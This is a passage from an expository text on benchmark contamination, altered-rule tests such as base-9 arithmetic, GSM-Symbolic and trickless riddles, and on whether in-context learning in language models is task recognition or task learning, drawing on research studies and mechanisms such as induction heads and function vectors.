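The lack of examples in the prompt therefore does not support Bubeck's premise, which requires that the training data contain nothing similar to the test. No test in English meets that condition literally, since at least its words appear in the training data. It is more useful to ask how similar the training material was, and whether the model's success depended on the similarity. Some researchers have looked for signs that a model was trained on the test questions. Others have altered familiar tasks so that memorized material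 no longer helps.

### Detecting contamination

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. Outsiders need indirect methods, such as checking whether the model can reproduce a marker planted in the benchmark's files, a long random string that no model could guess. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could reproduce the marker from BIG-bench. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirmed that portions of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and left the benchmark out of its results. Reproducing the marker is evidence that a model trained on the benchmark's files, but a model that can't reproduce it may still have trained on the questions, because a developer can delete the marker and people copy questions to other websites without it.

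Another method uses the probabilities that a model gives to text. Training makes the training text more probable, so a model that finds the test questions unusually easy to predict may have processed them before. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this for GSM8K, the collection of school word problems, by averaging over the length of each question:

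$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Each *x* is a token, *p* is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it, and *c* is the number of characters in the question. Dividing by *c* adjusts for question length and for differences in how models split text into tokens. A high value is only a hint, because some questions are predictable for other reasons.

The most direct method is to write new problems like those in the test. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K. They hired people to write the problems and forbade them to use chatbots. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers disagreed.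 The team also discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

The two tests were very similar. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a set of five succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models solved. Each prompt included five solved examples from GSM8K's training set, so the tests were few-shot, but they still show whether a model's success depended on having seen the questions before.

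| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 |

The largest gap was eight points, and the strongest models had none. Even Phi-2, one of the worst affected, solved half of a set of problems it could not have memorised. This is strong evidence that the models did not simply remember the answers to GSM8K.

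Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose. The Llemma model's published training data contained a few GSM8K questions, yet it had hardly any gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it didn't assign the questions especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model used in its training passed on information about the correct solutions. A developer can also produce a gap without any leak by training on many similar problems, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark.

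The strongest models may have had no gap because their developers were more careful about contamination, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not the problems had appeared in their training data. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without signs of a gap, and the company had no obvious reason to clean the data for that model alone.

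GSM1k's new problems were of a familiar type, a limit that matters for Bubeck's premise. Its writers imitated GSM8K so well that people couldn't tell the two apart. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids old questions by having a program generate new ones for 44 tasks, such as sorting lists and solving Sudoku puzzles. Most tasks have more than 10¹⁵ possible versions, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular one. But it may still have learned the method, since the web is full of advice on solving Sudoku. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they rule out only memory of particular problems, and they regard learning a general method from similar ones as the ability they want to measure. That is a sensible aim for a benchmark, but it leaves open whether a model can cope when the usual method no longer works.

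### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this by changing the rules of 11 tasks that models could already do. For example, they asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and one carries at nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 36, one starts with 7 + 6, which is thirteen, or one nine and four left over. One writes 4 and carries 1, and 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 84, compared with 83 in ordinary arithmetic. The procedure is otherwise the same as in base 10, so a model that follows it should do about equally well in either base.

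A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question to each task to check comprehension. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one, since a model that understands base 9 will go from 8 to 10. The table gives GPT-4's percentage scores on six of the tasks, using zero-shot prompts with an instruction to reason step by step.

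| Task | Usual rules | Altered rules | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10; base 9) | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a Python program does (list positions start at 0; at 1) | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (premises mostly true; rewritten to be false) | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving map coordinates for three objects (normal map; map turned by 180°) | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |
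| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (normal start; knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET (normal rule; one rule inverted) | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

GPT-4 did worse on every altered task, usually much worse. On the altered chess task, where a guess would be right half the time, it scored barely above chance even though it could correctly identify where the pieces stood. The other three models in the study also tended to do worse when the rules changed.

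The scores in different bases suggest why. Without being told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 82% right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, but only 38% in base 11 and 23% in base 9. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. McCoy and colleagues found the same frequency effect with shift ciphers.

Wu and colleagues also revisited drawing, the task that had impressed Bubeck. They asked GPT-4 for code that drew an object either normally or upside down, and banned the command that rotates a finished picture. People judged 86% of the upright drawings to be correct and 51% of the upside-down ones. GPT-4 sometimes ignored the instruction and drew the object upright, as with a house, and sometimes obeyed but produced something hard to recognise, as with a unicorn. If it knew the parts of a unicorn and could place them freely, it could draw one upside down by changing little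 more than the sign of some coordinates. The result suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on the usual layout, although people also find it hard to draw upside down.

An altered task may be harder. Sums in base 9 have three digits slightly more often than in base 10, and a musician finding a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its usual key. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but a few extra digits can't explain a fall from 98% to 39%. The study has a more serious gap, since it tested no people. Wu and colleagues believe people could cope with the new rules if they had enough time, which is plausible for base 9 on paper but less obvious for chess with swapped pieces.

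They also found that 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on base 9 sums to 88.4%, so its zero-shot score evidently understated what it could do. Wu and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. The models did better than chance on most altered tasks, and those that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the altered one too. GPT-4 seems to have had some general skill at these tasks and a good deal of skill that worked only under the usual rules.

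### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made much smaller changes. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. In a separate test called GSM-NoOp, they added a detail that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

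The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The prompts contained eight solved problems.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

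Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers lowered performance more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

Statisticians soon questioned the first part of this evidence. A model that gets 96 out of 100 questions right might get 93 or 99 on another hundred of equal difficulty. The standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 100), or about 2 percentage points, which gives a margin of roughly 4 points either way. o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points is within that margin. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple were wrong to treat the score on the original questions as exact. The Apple team conceded that its results would not be statistically significant on Ivanova's assumptions. The number of models whose scores fell adds little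 evidence, because all of them answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions.

That seems to be part of what happened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that lets difficulty vary by question. They found a significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, the effect also disappeared with each of four alternative prompts that reworded the solved examples. That left two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, whose results Długosz and colleagues could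 explain only by patterns learned in training.

Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim about reasoning was premature, which is fair. But a test of 100 questions can easily miss a real drop of three or four points, so the other 12 models may have had one. They also argue that mistakes with large numbers are failures of arithmetic, not reasoning, which makes sense if reasoning means working out which operations to perform. But large numbers are rarer in text, so a critic would expect a pattern matcher to have trouble with them too. GPT-4o's score hardly moved, so neither explanation is needed for it.

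These objections don't apply to the results with irrelevant details, which Długosz and colleagues did not study. When these were added, GPT-4o's score fell by 32 points, far more than chance or slightly larger numbers could explain. Some of the models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, each without the extra detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that almost every number in a school problem is needed to solve it, so a model that has learned from such problems will tend to use every number it is given.

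But some of their questions are less clear than the one about kiwis. In another, a customer buys bread and muffins, plans to donate some of each, and asks how much more the bread cost than the muffins. Many readers would wonder whether to leave out the donated items, just as Studdiford and Lupyan's readers assumed that the stove was in the story for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how many of the models' mistakes people would share. The scores also come from 2024, and even then o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 19 points while GPT-4o lost 32.

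### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers disagree about what altered versions of letter puzzles measure. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy problem zero-shot, often as well as university students or better. In one kind, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves on by one. Webb and colleagues saw GPT-3's results as a sign that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

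Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that such puzzles had been in print for decades, and that a claim of zero-shot reasoning needs evidence that rules out memory. They shuffled the alphabet and gave the new order in the prompt. Suppose the alphabet now begins m q d v k r t. If m q d v changes to m q d k, then d v k r should change to d v k t, because t now follows r. The rule is the same as before, but knowing the ordinary alphabet doesn't help. GPT-3 failed on simple variations like this, while people still did well.

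Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then ran a more systematic version in 2024. They moved between two and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested people, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People's accuracy stayed high, but the models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet became less familiar. Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could usually give the next letter in the new order, so misunderstanding the instructions did not explain the result.

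Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles test more than analogy. To solve them, a model must find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list and sometimes count two places along it. Language models were known to be bad at counting, even when no analogy was involved. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code to work out the positions, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did.

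This is a good reply to the charge that GPT-4 couldn't recognise the analogy. The code could find the positions of the letters, but GPT-4 still had to work out which rule connected them. The reply defends the original claim about GPT-3 less well, because GPT-3 had no such help and people didn't need to write a program. GPT-3's success on the ordinary puzzles evidently did depend on knowing the alphabet by heart, as Hodel and West suspected, even if its weakness was in counting rather than analogy. The dispute over large numbers in GSM-Symbolic is similar. In both cases, changing a familiar task also made a routine step harder, and the two sides disagree about whether that step is part of reasoning.

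### Riddles without the trick

The altered task can also be easier than the original. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick, and called the results "riddle riddles". In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, spends one night there and leaves on Sunday. The usual explanation is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because Monday comes after Sunday. Unlike tasks that use base 9 or a shuffled alphabet, most riddle riddles require no extra work, only attention to what the question says.

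They asked each of nine models all 60 questions ten times, requesting one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also had 100 people each answer three real riddles and three altered ones on paper. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers, and its marks agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240.

The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the real ones. These figures count any answer that makes logical sense, such as that the cowboy arrived just after midnight on Sunday and left later that day. If only the standard answer counts, people's scores drop to 77.4% on the altered riddles and 36.7% on the real ones. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of the altered riddles they got wrong.

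Fascendini and colleagues suspected that the models were remembering the original riddles, so they gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A shorter opening often doesn't identify the riddle, and a longer one leaves little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?". They counted a continuation as almost word for word if its similarity to the real text was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often six of the models reached this threshold, alongside their scores, both as percentages.

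| Model | Riddles continued almost word for word | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |

Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them, but this proves little on its own because a stronger model may be better at both. Fascendini and colleagues therefore also compared individual riddles, allowing for differences between models and between riddles. When a model remembered a riddle better by one standard deviation, its odds of solving the original rose by 43%, but its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%. For a model with an even chance on the altered version, that means a drop from 50% to about 43%. This comparison is more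 convincing than a score alone because general ability should help with both versions, while a remembered answer helps with the original and interferes with solving the altered one.

The comparison with people is less secure because each person answered a mixture of real and altered riddles and could notice that some questions were ordinary, while the models received every question separately. Asking how a cowboy could leave on Monday also seems to hint at a trick, so it's reasonable to look for one. But people received the same hint, and it doesn't excuse an answer that contradicts the question.

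People also had as much time as they wanted, while the models had to answer without extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues say that extended reasoning was off for all nine models, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen. The scores therefore show how models respond immediately to something that looks familiar. A model that reasoned at length might notice that the trick was missing.

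Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly accounted for the changes anyway. It could recite as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered versions, while each of the other models did so in more than a third. If it was reasoning by default before it answered, that could explain part of its lead. Either way, a model that has memorized a riddle can still answer an altered version as written.

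## In-context learning: learning a task or recognising one

Sixteen worked examples in the prompt more than doubled GPT-4's score on base 9 sums. The examples may have taught it how to add in base 9, or they may only have made clear that it should use a method it had already learned in training. Unlike a system that learns new rules from a few examples, one that only recognises familiar tasks cannot go beyond its training, although that training may cover so much that users seldom notice.

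### Definition and origin

A few-shot prompt consists of *n* solved examples, each with an input *x* and its correct output *y*, followed by a new input. The model's answer is the output it finds most probable as a continuation, which one can write, much as Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) do in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, as:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\;P(y\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n,x;\Theta)$$

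The parameters Θ stay the same throughout. In-context learning occurs when these answers are more accurate, on average over new inputs, than the model's answers with *n* = 0. This definition covers every way the examples could help, including by showing that the answer should be a single word.

The term "in-context learning" goes back to the GPT-3 paper of 2020. Brown and colleagues invented five types of word puzzle that were unlikely to be on the web, to test whether GPT-3 could learn a task from the prompt. The table gives the percentage GPT-3 solved.

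| Puzzle | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscrambling all but the first and last two letters | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Unscrambling all but the first and last letter | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Restoring a reversed word ("stcejbo") | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

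GPT-3 could hardly do any of the puzzles without examples, so Brown and colleagues thought that it was learning them from the prompt, though they could not rule out similar puzzles in the training data. But a single example improved the score on the symbol puzzle more than the next 99 together, which suggests that much of the benefit came from identifying the puzzle. GPT-3 may already have been able to clean up garbled text, since the web contains plenty of it. It also failed completely at reversing words, which most people would learn from one example. This is partly because models work with tokens instead of letters, but that was a handicap in the other puzzles too.

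In another test, the prompt defined invented words and GPT-3 had to use them. When the prompt defined "to screeg" something as to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". It must have got that meaning from the prompt, but it picked up only a new name for a familiar action.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already knows from training. In task learning, it uses them to work out a new rule for mapping inputs to outputs.

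### Recognition as Bayesian inference

The best-known theory of in-context learning describes task recognition. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model treats the examples as evidence about a hidden concept that they share. In a simplified form, with *r* for a possible rule and *D* for the examples, the theory is:

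$$P(r\mid D)=\frac{P(r)\prod_{i}P(y_i\mid x_i,r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r')\prod_{i}P(y_i\mid x_i,r')}\qquad P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{r}P(y\mid x,r)\,P(r\mid D)$$

*P*(*r*) is the prior probability of the rule, before any examples, and depends on how common the rule was in training. The first formula updates this probability according to how well the rule fits the examples. The second combines the predictions of all the rules, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

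Suppose a model knows two rules, "double the number", with a prior of 0.8, and "square the number", with a prior of 0.2. The example 2→4 fits both, so the probabilities don't change. The next example, 3→9, fits only squaring, unless it contains an error. If the chance of that error is 1%, squaring scores 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 and doubling scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Dividing each score by their sum gives squaring a probability of 0.96, so the model will answer 25 when given 5. One example has changed its answer from 10 to 25, but the model has learned nothing new about how to square.

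Suppose the examples come from the rule *x*³ − 4, so that 2→4 and 3→23. The first example again fits both known rules and the second fits neither, so the probabilities go back to 0.8 and 0.2. Given the input 4, the model answers 8, but the correct answer is 60. More examples won't help, because they all fit doubling and squaring equally badly. Recognition has failed, and the model can only succeed by considering a rule that is not on its list.

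Even a model that does so needs some way to choose between new rules. The straight line 19*x* − 34 also fits both examples and gives 42 for an input of 4. A Bayesian could start with a prior over all polynomials that favours simpler ones, and would eventually "recognise" *x*³ − 4 among them. Most people would call that learning. The theory therefore rules out learning new tasks only if the prior is limited to tasks in the training data.

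Wies and colleagues proved that a model can identify a task from a reasonably small number of examples, and concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Their proof assumes that the training data is a mixture of tasks that includes the test task, and that each task in the mixture has at least some minimum frequency. Under those assumptions the model has no new task to learn, so the proof does not show that real models can only identify tasks.

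Real language models also depart from the theory, so Bayesian inference is at best an approximate description of what they do. In the simplified formula, the order of the examples makes no difference, but Xie and colleagues found that it affected the networks they trained on artificial data. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study from the same year which found that language models break another rule of Bayesian learning, the martingale property. Under this rule, someone who thinks the next toss of a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads should not expect further tosses to move that estimate in a particular direction.

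### Examples with the wrong labels

If examples only help a model recognise a task, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets for tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. They used six language models, each in two ways, and usually put 16 examples in the prompt. In one condition, they replaced the correct answer in every example with one drawn at random.

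With random labels, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points on tasks with a fixed set of labels and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried only wrong ones. MetaICL, a model with 774 million parameters, kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. GPT-J, with 6 billion, kept 97% on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points on tasks with fixed labels.

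Other changes reduced accuracy more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. With ordinary prompting, using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points. The examples evidently helped by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured these contributions in four chat models. Most of the improvement from five random examples came from correcting the form of the answers. Without examples, a model may answer "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative, or express a permitted answer in words that the marking program doesn't accept. Among answers that already had the right form, the examples corrected many but made about as many others wrong. Incorrect labels hardly affected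 the improvement in form, which explains why they had reduced accuracy so little. A detailed instruction worked about as well as examples.

Some few-shot gains may come from memorised training data. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that adding examples usually brought out more memorised data than a zero-shot prompt did. The inputs had the largest effect, even without their labels. When few-shot prompts beat zero-shot ones, performance was very strongly correlated with memorisation. The correlation doesn't show that memorisation caused the gains, but examples from a public dataset may help a model retrieve memorised data from it as well as identify the task.

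Random labels can't show whether a model can learn from labels, because they contain no consistent rule. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored the model's answers by the labels' usual meanings, so a model that followed the examples would score well below the 50% expected from guessing.

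Flipping the labels in the examples had little effect on small models. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 50% but no lower, as if the examples had cancelled what it had learned in training without replacing it. OpenAI's later text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it was usually following the examples. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. A second experiment used the meaningless words "foo" and "bar" as labels, which reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones.

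The two studies' results are compatible. Random labels give no consistent pattern to learn, so even a model that can learn from labels may rely on what it already knows, whereas flipped labels do give a consistent pattern. The models that kept most of their accuracy when Min and colleagues gave them only wrong labels were also small, like those that ignored flipped labels in the later study. Pan and colleagues found the same division between recognising a task and learning one in three families of models. Task recognition alone gave fairly good results but did not improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples.

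The tests with flipped labels and with "foo" and "bar" both show that the prompt can override a model's habits, but neither requires a new concept. With flipped labels, a model can classify the review as usual and swap the two words. With "foo" and "bar", it only has to match each word to a familiar category. Jerry Wei and colleagues have better evidence of learning from a test where an arbitrary linear boundary divided lists of numbers into two groups. The largest models did better than chance, although no familiar category could have helped them.

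Later training has mixed effects. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, was better than the original at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". But it also relied more on the ordinary meanings of words, and its accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were flipped. Model size alone did not determine whether a model followed flipped labels. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flipped-label test on versions of the open Olmo 3 models saved at many points during pretraining. On IMDB film reviews, the small models consistently kept the usual labels. The larger ones often followed the examples, but their behaviour could reverse from one saved version to the next.

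### Copying a pattern and carrying a task

Researchers have found two mechanisms inside language models that could produce in-context learning. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described the simpler one, the induction head, in 2022. It is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a story mentions "Zorvath Blick" and, a page later, "Zorvath" again, and that each name is a single token:

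1. In an early layer, another head passes information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Blick" now carries the information that "Zorvath" came just before.
2. When the model reaches the second "Zorvath", the induction head looks for earlier positions that carry this information, and finds "Blick".
3. It copies "Blick" forward, which makes that name more likely as the next token.

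The procedure finds what followed last time and predicts it again. It works for names the model has never processed, so it is general in a limited way. A looser version could match similar items instead of identical ones, and copy the label of the example most like the new question. Long and colleagues saw this sort of behaviour when they chose examples similar to each question. Accuracy improved, and the models' answers closely followed the labels of those examples.

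Eric Todd and colleagues described the other mechanism, the function vector, in a paper of 2024. They looked for a list of numbers inside the model that represents the whole task:

1. They gave a model many prompts with examples of one task, such as finding opposites: hot→cold, big→small, and then a new word.
2. They recorded the output of certain attention heads at the end of each prompt, averaged it over the prompts, and added up the averages. The result is the function vector for opposites.
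3. They then gave the model a word such as "fast" with no examples, and added the vector to its internal activity.
4. The model tended to answer "slow".

The vector also works for words that were not in the examples, so it can't be a copy of any answer. It determines which operation the later layers perform. For opposites, this looks like task recognition, since the model must have learned in training that slow is the opposite of fast. But a vector computed from examples could in principle also represent an operation that did not appear in training.

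Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, just when models suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models they could show that the heads caused this improvement, but in large ones they could show only that the two happened at the same time. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two mechanisms directly in 2025 by switching off each type of head in 12 language models. Accuracy on few-shot tasks depended mainly on the heads that produce function vectors, especially in larger models. Many of these heads began as induction heads and changed during training, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

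The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier text becomes to predict as a document goes on, and copying helps with this because documents repeat many names and phrases. Yin and Steinhardt measured whether a model solves the task in the examples, which matters more for general intelligence. On that measure, simple copying is not the main explanation for in-context learning.

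In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied the Pythia models, which are available in many sizes and at many stages of training. They concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

### When the examples fit two rules

Wen and colleagues also set up prompts in which copying a pattern and doing the task lead to different answers. One prompt gives 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by the question 68 − 60. A model answers 8 if it does the arithmetic and 4 if it continues the sequence of answers. The full test had 32 examples, with answers counting up from 1.

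The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining. After 2.19 trillion it got none right, and after 2.21 trillion it was back at 81.7%. Its accuracy on ten common datasets was stable throughout pretraining. Similar jumps occurred when all the answers in the examples were the same. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, copied more often, and its accuracy on one letter-counting test stayed near 0% throughout.

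Wen and colleagues describe a model that copies as a "parrot" and one that does the sum as an "intelligence". This is a little unfair to the model that copies, because every example fits both rules, just as 2→4 fits both doubling and squaring. The examples therefore can't show which rule the user wants, and a score of 0% doesn't show that the model was unable to do the sum or to learn from examples. But most people would notice the counting and still answer 8, because the prompt contains a question. A model that answers the question at one stage of training and ignores it shortly afterwards has no stable preference for the sensible interpretation. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the jumps with flipped labels, where only one rule fits the examples.

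The team thinks that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited space in the network, and that the latest stretch of training data determines which wins. Experiments support parts of this explanation. A single training step hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the jumps were not momentary noise. When the researchers continued training on data chosen to favour one mechanism, the behaviour settled in that direction, though they tested this on only one kind of prompt. Wang, Tang and colleagues had already found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tends to be worse where the competition is stronger.

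The jumps may also affect the finished model. Wen and colleagues took two saved versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one that did well on their prompts and one that did badly, and trained both on mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the second 29.8%. Two versions are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that ordinary benchmarks can miss a difference in how well a model's skills will generalise.

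### From training tasks to new ones

Researchers can be certain which tasks are new to a network if they train a small one from scratch on artificial tasks, as Li and Webb did. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight weights, **w**. An input was a list of eight numbers, **x**, and the output was their weighted sum plus random noise. The network received up to 16 input-output pairs from one task and had to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.

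The advantage of such a simple problem is that one can calculate the best possible answers under two assumptions. If the task must be one of the *M* tasks used in training, the best estimate of its weights is an average of the training tasks:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,\mathbf w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\mathbf w^{(i)}\!\cdot\mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

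A training task counts for more if it fits the examples better, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the weights could instead be any numbers drawn from a bell curve, the best estimate comes from a standard statistical method called ridge regression, which uses only the examples in the prompt:

$$\hat{\mathbf w}_{\text{gen}}=(X^{\mathsf T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf y$$

*X* contains the inputs, **y** contains the outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. Both estimates are Bayesian and differ only in their prior. One prior limits the estimate to recognising a task from the prompt, while the other allows it to learn one.

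Suppose each task has a single weight, the training tasks were multiplying by 1 and by 3, and the new task is multiplying by 5, with the examples 1→5 and 2→10. The memorising estimate of the multiplier is almost exactly 3, the closest training task, so it predicts 12 for an input of 4. With a noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression estimates the multiplier as 25 / 5.25 = 4.76 and predicts 19, close to the true value of 20.

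Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising estimate and failed on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Further training on the same tasks pushed networks below the threshold towards memorising, but made networks above it better at new tasks.

The memorising estimate is by definition the best one for the training tasks, so networks above the threshold did better on new tasks by doing slightly worse on the ones they were trained on. This is direct evidence that in-context learning can go beyond recognising training tasks. Like Li and Webb's results, it gives some support to Bubeck's idea about varied data. But every task was a weighted sum, and the new tasks differed from the old only in their eight weights, which were drawn from the same bell curve. The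 experiment doesn't show that such a network could handle a rule like *x*³ − 4.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used new tasks that differed more from the training tasks. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and they trained each network only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Networks trained on a narrow range failed outside it. Once the range reached about 120°, they did equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the centre of the training range. With noisy outputs, the range had to reach about 135°. An ideal Bayesian who assumed that every task fell within the training range would never choose a direction outside it, so the networks again did better by departing from the best solution for their training.

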